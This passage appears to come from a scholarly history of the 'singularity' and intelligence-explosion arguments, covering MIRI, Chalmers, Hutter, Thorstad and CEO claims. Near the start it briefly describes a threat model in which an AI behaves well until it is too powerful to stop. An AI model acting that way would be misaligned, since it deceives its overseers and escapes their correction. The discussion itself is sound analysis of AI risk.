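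Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set out the institute's later position. They argued that the danger was a machine's indifference to people, and dismissed stories of robots that resent their masters. A machine far more capable than people might find other uses for the energy and materials they need to live. It might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, so a design that looked safe at first could still be dangerous.

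Their remedy was "Friendly AI", a machine that would keep its good intentions as it redesigned itself. They illustrated it with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to, because he could foresee the killing that would follow. A machine with good aims should likewise reject any change to itself that would spoil them. Good had hoped that a docile machine would tell people how to control it, but the institute wanted to settle the machine's aims before it became powerful.

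The Gandhi argument works only if the machine can correctly predict what each change will do. Yudkowsky and colleagues recognized that the machine might have to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophic mistake. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling its aims, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 63%. They hoped very strong guarantees were possible because a computer chip is almost perfectly predictable, but offered no method for obtaining them. Stable aims would also make an error in the original aims very hard to correct.

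### The Summits and Singularity University

The institute became best known for a conference, the Singularity Summit, which it first held at Stanford in 2006. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Vinge, Minsky and the investor Peter Thiel among the speakers that year. It also lists two critics, the science writer John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, executive editor of *IEEE Spectrum*, which had attacked the idea of the singularity four months earlier.

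*The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), an account by a Summit attendee, predicts that people will soon reject business plans that leave out the singularity. The attendee came away convinced that nobody could still dismiss the idea as implausible, but called whether it would happen "a slightly different question". According to Myers (2009), the next Summit drew more than 800 people to New York, and a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included David Chalmers, who would soon become the first leading philosopher to examine the subject carefully.

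Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, on NASA's Ames campus in California. Google and several entrepreneurs paid for it. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, reports that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first nine-week graduate program. The university also sold ten-day courses to executives. Diamandis promised to show them how technology might change their companies over the next five to ten years. This is an ordinary planning period, and changes within it do not require a singularity in any sense.

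### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" to mean such different things that Yudkowsky tried to sort them into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
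| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as smart can predict what a superhuman mind will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

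Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another, while the strong claims tended to conflict. Suppose somebody predicts the world of 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer power past the arrival of superhuman AI. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can make that prediction, while the strong explosion claim implies that it underestimates the speed of progress, because machines rather than people will set the pace of research. These two claims also conflict with each other, though he did not spell this out, because anyone who expects a runaway process to end in superintelligence is already predicting something about the world after superhuman minds appear.

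Yudkowsky did not accept that such minds are completely unpredictable. The institute's 2010 paper points out that engineers could inspect the chess computer Deep Blue and find that it searches for winning positions, even though they could not foresee its moves. The hope for Friendly AI depends on being able to predict a machine's aims even when its actions cannot be predicted.

Yudkowsky compared the runaway process to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round contains about 117 improvements for every one at the start. If it is 0.9, the process dies out after a total of about ten improvements. A small difference in the average decides whether there is an explosion, but Yudkowsky gave no measurement of the average in the essay.

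Many researchers later stopped using "singularity" because it had too many meanings. Writers had to explain which one they intended, and many readers would still think of Kurzweil's dates and the hope of living forever. Researchers still use "intelligence explosion", which describes a single mechanism. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for example, distinguishes explosions by whether AI has to improve only software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

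The institute also had a commercial reason to change its name. When it sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, it agreed to take a new name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

### Engineers and AI researchers respond

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional society for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008. The lead article, *Waiting for the Rapture*, was openly hostile, mostly to Kurzweil's belief that some people then alive would live indefinitely. It declared that "we all know it's wrong" and complained that believers predicted fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short" that they might escape death themselves.

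Someone who hopes to live forever has a motive to find an early date, which is a fair reason to distrust some of the forecasts. It is less relevant to Solomonoff, who would have been about 110 at his own infinity point. The writer also conceded much of what Good and Vinge had assumed, calling the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and a conscious machine a matter of time. They disagreed mainly about how long it would take and whether people could move their minds into computers. Good's argument does not rely on consciousness or uploading.

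The magazine had deliberately invited mostly people who had not taken a public position on the singularity. Geraci found that most of them thought a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of these thought it was centuries away at the earliest. Only Hanson and Vinge argued for a singularity. Horgan and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejected the idea. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, thought that people arrived at the idea by taking exponential growth to its logical conclusion, and that its boldness discouraged them from doubting it. Kurzweil replied that such critics were imagining progress as a straight line.

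The most authoritative response came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's page on the study lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. David Waltz, one of the few researchers who publicly predicted human-level AI in the 1980s, also served. The panel's instructions, which cited Good and Vinge, were to consider both the nature and the timing of possible successes in AI.

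Members of the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. They presented their discussions in a one-hour session that July, according to the conference program, IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). Horvitz and Selman published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the next month.

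The panel was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. It still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems. It also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Its nearer-term worries included malicious software that could study a person for a long time and then secretly act against them.

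Horvitz and Selman did not say in the report why the panel considered an explosion unlikely. A critic who came across the report later complained, fairly, of finding nothing from the panel that justified its position. Some panelists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to work out how likely the different kinds were, and it is hard to reassure the public about the probability of something that experts have not yet defined. The report also gave no estimate of timing, although the panel had been free to make one.

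The report offers a clue to the panel's reasons when it contrasts the rapid advances that had alarmed the biologists of 1975 with progress in AI, which AI scientists openly described as somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a good reason to expect no explosion soon, but it did not show what would happen if machines eventually took over the research, and it could quickly go out of date. About five years later, Selman reported in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that many AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He said the main cause was machine perception, which was finally starting to work.

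### The comparison with religion

The headline *Waiting for the Rapture* alludes to an old joke in which critics called the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". Some evangelical Christians believe that in the Rapture, God will carry the faithful up to heaven. Horgan made a similar comparison in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He listed Yudkowsky among smart people whose beliefs he found preposterous, next to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

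Geraci turned the joke into a scholarly argument. In the abstract of *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he named three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief:

- people feel alienated in the present world;
- they long for a heavenly new one;
- they expect to live there in purified bodies.

He found all three in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men describe the body as limiting what people can learn and condemning them to die. They expect a world of pure computation that people will enter by uploading their minds into machines, and they hope to recreate the dead as simulations. In their books, evolution makes this outcome inevitable, as God's plan does in the older texts.

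The resemblance is real, but much stronger for some authors than for others. Neither Good's 1965 argument nor Solomonoff's involves new bodies or resurrection. Geraci's main subject was what he called Apocalyptic AI, not the intelligence explosion in general, and he noted exceptions even among popular authors. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

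Geraci also tried to show that these beliefs had become influential. In a survey he ran through robotics websites, 30% of hobbyists had read at least one of the books. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed the claims. The US Congress invited Kurzweil to speak for a nanotechnology bill, which became law in 2003, and a congressional committee discussed the singularity in a 2007 report. The survey measured reading rather than belief, and its respondents had chosen to answer. Kurzweil's invitation shows that legislators listened to him, but they had many other reasons to fund nanotechnology. This is better evidence that the idea was widely known than that religion helped to shape policy, which was Geraci's larger claim.

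For comparison, he described Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. In 1928 some people offered prayers to a golden automaton built to celebrate the emperor's accession. He inferred that religious background affects how a society responds to machines, and that the apocalyptic story is only one possibility. This is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion.

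Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, answered the "Rapture of the Nerds" charge in a talk at an AAAI conference a year after the panel's report. One of the routes he now considered credible was "Digital Gaia", a world in which tiny networked sensors and computers fill nearly every object. If that resembled any religion, he said, it was animism, the belief that ordinary things have spirits. He thought people could find religious analogies everywhere because technology had begun to touch the deepest questions about the mind. Yudkowsky, less patient, called "geek religion" a fourth meaning of the singularity, which he said people invented after reading a blog post about a newspaper article, without understanding any of the three real theses.

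A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, but the resemblance affects how much weight to give to the number of believers. If many people would find a promise of immortality attractive whether or not anyone could keep it, its popularity is weak evidence that anyone can. We have to judge the arguments about hardware, design and feedback separately from their popularity, because they are the same whoever accepts them.

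Geraci (2018) came close to this view in *Engineering Prophecies*. He first treated the forecasts' likeness to apocalyptic religion as a reason to doubt them, because no apocalyptic vision had yet come true. He then granted that measured progress in computing was at least better evidence than a dream, and turned to ordinary objections that do not depend on that likeness: exponential growth cannot last, resources are limited, and a program that suggests email replies is far from a godlike machine.

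Scholars still use his interpretation. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) cites it to describe a promise, made by Moravec and Kurzweil and repeated by their successors, that technology will repair the world, lengthen the body's life and free the mind from the body.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AI

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political argument. They argued that so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly what earlier writers meant by human-level AI, because of a "TESCREAL bundle" of seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, they coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for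 the site.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, summarizes their thesis that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, gives their reasons. Eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and the other ideologies are closely connected to it. The same people often belong to several of the groups, and members share an expectation of either utopia or doom and a preoccupation with intelligence and IQ. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given tens of billions of dollars to related causes.

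Gebru and Torres also argued that AGI is an unsafe goal whatever its origins, because engineers test a product against its intended uses and cannot design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They wanted researchers to build systems with well-defined purposes instead. They thought talk of machines destroying humanity let companies call themselves safety organizations while avoiding responsibility for harm they were already doing.

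The history of the Summits partly supports the claim that these communities influenced the companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, both spoke at that year's Summit, and Thiel became one of their first investors. It is much harder to show that eugenics explains what such people wanted. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist, but people can adopt a movement's hopes without its founders' prejudices. The paper's strongest argument, the one about testing, does not depend on the eugenic history.

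James Hughes, who directs a transhumanist institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied that this was a conspiracy theory because it treated a collection of differing philosophies as the program of a Silicon Valley elite. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the philosophies' flaws, and they were still making this case in July 2025 in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. *Against TESCREALISM* objects to the form of the argument, because anyone can discredit a belief by inventing a category that groups it with bad ones. This objection does not fully answer Gebru and Torres, who offered historical and financial links to show that their category was not arbitrary.

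Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines singularitarianism as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, effective altruism as a community, and longtermism as a view about ethics. Singularitarianism, as defined here, is a prediction. Someone could accept it and find the prospect appalling, and evidence about its supporters' morals would not make it less likely to come true.

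### The word returns among company leaders

While many researchers avoided the word "singularity", the heads of AI companies took it up again. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that began "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and robots to do tasks in the real world perhaps in 2027. He also expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, but thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

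Altman's evidence for a takeoff was that AI tools were helping people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it differed from a system updating its own code without human help. Fortune (2025) reported heated debate over his essay and wrote that new research suggested he might be right about AI beginning to improve itself.

Altman's essay combines all three of Yudkowsky's schools. He took the feedback loop from the intelligence explosion school and the metaphor from the event horizon school, but his main claim was about accelerating change. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential growth does look like this. At any time, something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger than it was ten years earlier and about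 a thousand times smaller than it will be ten years later. But this means no date on the curve is special, so it is unclear what threshold anyone has passed.

Altman's horizon metaphor works better if it refers to crossing a horizon, which a traveler may not notice, rather than seeing past one. He found the present "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Vinge had used the black hole for almost the opposite purpose, to suggest that nobody could describe the other side. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi criticized Altman for trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

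Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, announced in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity". He was speaking on a podcast with Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University, as xAI completed a $20 billion funding round. LaPresse (2026) reports that he compared the singularity to an event horizon because it was a "point of no return", and expected it to lead to extraordinary abundance. His description, too, leaves out Vinge's claim about unpredictability. Ma (2026) reports that a month later Musk described a new social network, on which AI agents talked to one another, as the beginning of the singularity.

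Altman went further in July 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as saying on another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that he had been waiting for it all his life. Musk repeated his own claim soon afterward, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things". Axios cited upheavals at the leading laboratories as evidence for their view. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for example, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company that aimed eventually to automate AI research. This is good evidence that experienced researchers consider the feedback loop achievable, but it does not show that the company has automated AI research yet.

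Others were unimpressed. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported an expert's view that a recent security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, did not prove Altman right. Electrek (2026) noted that in 2024 Musk had predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026, and suggested he was trying to distract attention from Tesla's falling sales. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that outlandish claims were practically part of a chief executive's job and that Altman's 2025 essay had never defined "singularity".

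Marcus's complaint about definitions is more useful than the suspicions about motives, since a chief executive with something to sell may still be right. Musk's phrase "superhuman at many things" describes a much lower standard than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and computers have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1940s.

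## The philosophers' version of the argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, supplied the exact definitions that most discussions of the singularity lacked. He had been interested in the idea since he was a graduate student in the early 1990s, and he developed it further after being invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, set out the argument in numbered steps so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which step was wrong.

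### From AI to AI++

Chalmers used three terms:

- AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
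3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claimed much less than Good or Kurzweil had. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers did not count a lack of ability as a defeater. If he had, the conclusion would have meant little more than that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. He admitted that the distinction is blurry, and that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of ability.

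He had two main arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. For the second premise, he argued that people would probably arrive at AI by an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning qualifies because programmers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it doesn't qualify because parents can't get more intelligent children by becoming better at conceiving them.

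The arguments for these two premises fit together awkwardly. Chalmers later treated emulation as his main support for the first premise, but he had already conceded that it is not clearly an extendible method, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He expected emulated brains to help people find a better method. The success of large neural networks has since made this less of a problem, because companies built them by machine learning and have kept extending that method.

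### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is a stricter form of Good's argument about design. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. This requires what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

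Chalmers pointed out that the thesis might fail because a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%. The table compares this case with steady gains and with gains that shrink by a tenth each time (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on). Human intelligence is set at 1.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is a tenth smaller than the last | Each gain is half the last |
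|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.64 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 2.65 | 1.21 |

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines pass 100 times the human level in the 49th generation. If each gain is half the previous one, they never get more than about 21% above the human level. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the previous one, they never exceed about 2.65 times the human level. If the first gain is 10% and later gains are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence grows without limit but takes about 620 generations to double.

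Chalmers had little evidence that gains would hold steady. He observed that a small difference in design ability seems to make a large difference to what people design. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that concern intelligence itself.

He also combined the argument with Yudkowsky's series. If each generation takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years. Physics would prevent this, as Chalmers noted. Even finishing the first 49 generations on that schedule would require the last designers to think roughly 280 trillion times as fast as the first. But if speed stopped rising at about a thousand times the original, the 49 generations would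 still take only four years and about one month, provided that design required only thinking.

Chalmers restated the argument without referring to intelligence, for readers who doubt that it is a single quantity. Let G be some measurable ability, such as programming, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. Suppose that people have G = 1 and can build a machine with G = 1.1. If G′ rises at least in proportion to G, that machine can build one with G of at least 1.21, which can build one with G of at least 1.33. Other abilities will also explode if they rise along with G. Chalmers found this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

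### The replies of 2012

The journal devoted two issues in 2012 to 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven who were sympathetic, three who were mildly skeptical and seven who rejected it.

Several of the skeptics thought Chalmers had misunderstood intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed having a body in a real environment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give a machine a body and the company of other machines, and that the argument works just as well if we replace "intelligence" with "understanding". This answers the claim that machines must lack these things, but not the weaker objection that a machine learning from the physical world can learn only as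 fast as physical events unfold.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be biased toward human abilities. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade and culture was developing too. Chalmers noted that at that rate people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might amount to AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

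Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who had warned of an "AI Winter" in 1984, pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required each generation to improve on the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but defining such a generation does not make it possible. McDermott also argued, in *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), that no extendible methods exist unless P = NP. If P = NP, computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists believe is false. But Chalmers needed extendible methods only for the short step from AI to AI+, and a program can get better at typical problems without solving every case quickly.

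The AI researcher Igor Aleksander doubted that intelligence is enough to design minds. He thought that designing a mind better than one's own requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning all let engineers build things they do not fully understand. Uziel Awret, who edited the issues, reports in his *Introduction* (2012) that Aleksander also argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. This claim directly challenges the proportionality thesis, yet Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the thesis, since the success of his own argument might depend largely on it.

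A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of Good's argument. If we trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thought the parody probably fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains have limited capacity. Since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form alone cannot make Good's argument convincing. We also need some reason to think that designing machines differs from training teachers.

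Chalmers expected motives to be the most likely defeater. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its interests, as in the story Good had recalled in 1965. A single AI+ that wanted successors could be enough to start the process, though any earlier AI+ might stop it. When Chalmers discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a rival would then get there first. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan also took motivational defeaters seriously, according to Awret, while McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck thought limits on the technology more likely.

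### What observers would see

Chalmers argued that even if minds can't get much better than human ones, a being that did in one second what hundreds of the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years would still be far beyond us. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked whether anyone would experience such a speed explosion as an explosion of intelligence.

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who thought a singularity might well happen this century, imagined a society of minds running as software in a simulated world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, because everything they could use as a clock speeds up too. Inhabitants who can observe the physical world see it slow down. If computing power grows hyperbolically, their endless future fits into a finite time outside, and the outside world appears to them to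 stop. Hutter compared this to a black hole in reverse, since outsiders watching somebody fall into a black hole see the traveler slow down.

People outside would see the minds speed up. For a while they could record events and play them back in slow motion, falling further and further behind, but eventually their equipment would not keep up. They might also fail to recognize the intelligence in what they saw, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. If the society kept rebuilding a fixed amount of matter into better computers, outsiders would see only a strange physical process. If it took over more and more matter, they would have to flee. They would not witness unlimited intelligence in either case.

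Chalmers thought Hutter was probably right that outsiders would miss most of the process, but doubted that everything inside would speed up equally. The inhabitants would probably have some slower process to compare themselves with, as an AI researcher working on real chips does, and better algorithms would change the quality of their thinking. Hutter also considered a mind that speeds up while its environment does not. Such a mind can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn from limited information.

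Hutter then asked whether intelligence has a maximum. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a player with a perfect strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though finding it may take more computing than is physically possible. For the general case, Hutter and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as expected performance across every possible environment, with simpler environments given more weight. Scores run from 0 to 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's algorithmic probability, has the top score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines can approach the maximum but never reach it.

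Whether such progress counts as an explosion depends on the scale, as does any claim that one system is 10% more intelligent than another. A chess program whose score rises from 0.99 to 0.999 has gained less than 1%. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same program has gone from 100 to 1,000, and this measure approaches infinity as the score nears 1. Hutter found the first scale more natural, but noted that a tiny advantage can decide a competition. Chalmers had admitted the same difficulty in 2010, writing that any measure on which his argument succeeds almost certainly has a rescaled version on which it fails.

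### A case without a growth law

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute predicted a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technology grows exponentially, or even that progress in AI would speed up. They named no particular year and left open how people would build such an AI. They looked for outcomes that many different paths lead to, much as evolution has produced eyes in many separate groups of animals.

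They argued that a human-level machine of any design would have advantages over a person simply because it was software. It could use more hardware than fits inside a skull. Its signals could travel at up to the speed of light, about four million times the 75 meters per second at which a nerve fiber carries them. People could copy it as soon as it was trained, and its copies could share the same goals. It could also inspect and edit its own code.

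These are good reasons to expect AI+ soon after AI, but weaker reasons to expect AI++, because a machine gets many of these advantages only once. A successor that was also software would need some further improvement to be better. Editing code might provide that improvement repeatedly, but only if the machine kept finding changes worth making, which is again the question of proportionality.

### Thorstad's objections

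In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad mainly disputed the hypothesis's claims about growth. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might come close to the human level. But he denied that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

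Thorstad began by arguing that very fast growth seldom lasts, as von Foerster's population curve illustrates, so a forecast that it will last needs unusually strong evidence. This is a fair demand to make of the most dramatic versions of the argument. In one model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A forecast of slower or briefer growth needs less evidence.

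He next argued that good ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and those that remain are harder even for a more capable researcher. Economists have measured declining research productivity in several fields, including chip design. But an intelligence explosion would also multiply the number of researchers, so total output need not fall.

Thorstad's third reason was bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Mining, power generation and the construction of chip factories may all be hard to speed up. Thorstad concluded that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. This overstates the point, because progress in his own example still becomes up to ten times as fast.

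He also pointed to physical limits. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits mean that growth will eventually end, though not necessarily soon. Chalmers had accepted that limits exist but argued that human brains are probably far from them.

Thorstad's last reason was that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modeling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The results from games are weaker evidence than they look, because the ratings are logarithmic. Every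 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to an opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. This is an example of Hutter's problem of scale, but it does not undermine the results for weather and oil.

Thorstad then argued that the example of Turing offers little evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement, because it comes from one moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers had also conflated intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support from Chalmers's paper.

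Bostrom had offered a more detailed argument, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the machine further. If the machines do the designing, effort rises in proportion to their intelligence, I. If difficulty is constant, dI/dt = I, and growth is exponential. If it falls as 1/I, dI/dt = I², and growth is hyperbolic. To justify falling difficulty, Bostrom supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant. By one estimate, keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

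This correction weakens the model less than Thorstad thought. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. The model assumes that when machines do the research, research effort will rise in proportion to capacity. If it had done so over those years, it would have risen three-million-fold when an eighteenfold rise was enough to keep the pace steady, so growth would still have run away. Thorstad's other correction, that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware, does threaten Bostrom's conclusion.

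Defenders of an intelligence explosion have since addressed the objection that ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Hutter had thought an explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims only that AI might bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Thorstad's objections do not rule this out, and he set aside weaker economic claims, which he considered contentious but worth serious consideration.

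Thorstad thought it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. AI researchers were more divided about a milder claim. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them how likely it was that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was 41% to 60%, as it had been in 2016, though respondents could have given the same answer for very different reasons.

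### What evidence could test the third premise

The argument depends most on the third premise, because the first two could be true even if machines became somewhat more intelligent than people and then leveled off. The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, which is an empirical claim, so philosophical analysis cannot establish it.

Biology might provide some evidence. *New report*, an announcement of Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, suggests that the growth of human ancestors' brains is a sign of increasing returns to brain size. This evidence is indirect, because natural selection might have favored larger brains due to a change in the environment, and evolution did not involve minds designing minds.

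A better test would follow several generations of AI systems and measure how much each one contributed to the next. Researchers would have to separate that contribution from the effects of extra hardware and human help, and choose the measurement scale before seeing the results. Time or money saved in reaching a fixed goal would be a better measure than test scores, whose units are arbitrary.

Even good measurements might not show how far the process would go. In the table above, steady gains lead to 1.61 after five generations, and gains that shrink by a tenth each time lead to 1.48. These would be hard to distinguish using measurements with an error of 10%, yet by the fiftieth generation the first series is at 117 and the second has almost stopped growing at 2.64.

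## Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs into diminishing returns

Economists study a more measurable version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis by asking how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, and whether that amount falls as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Solomonoff had assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computers improve, however advanced they already are. If we relax both parts of that assumption, his equations give a condition for runaway self-improvement.

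### The condition on returns

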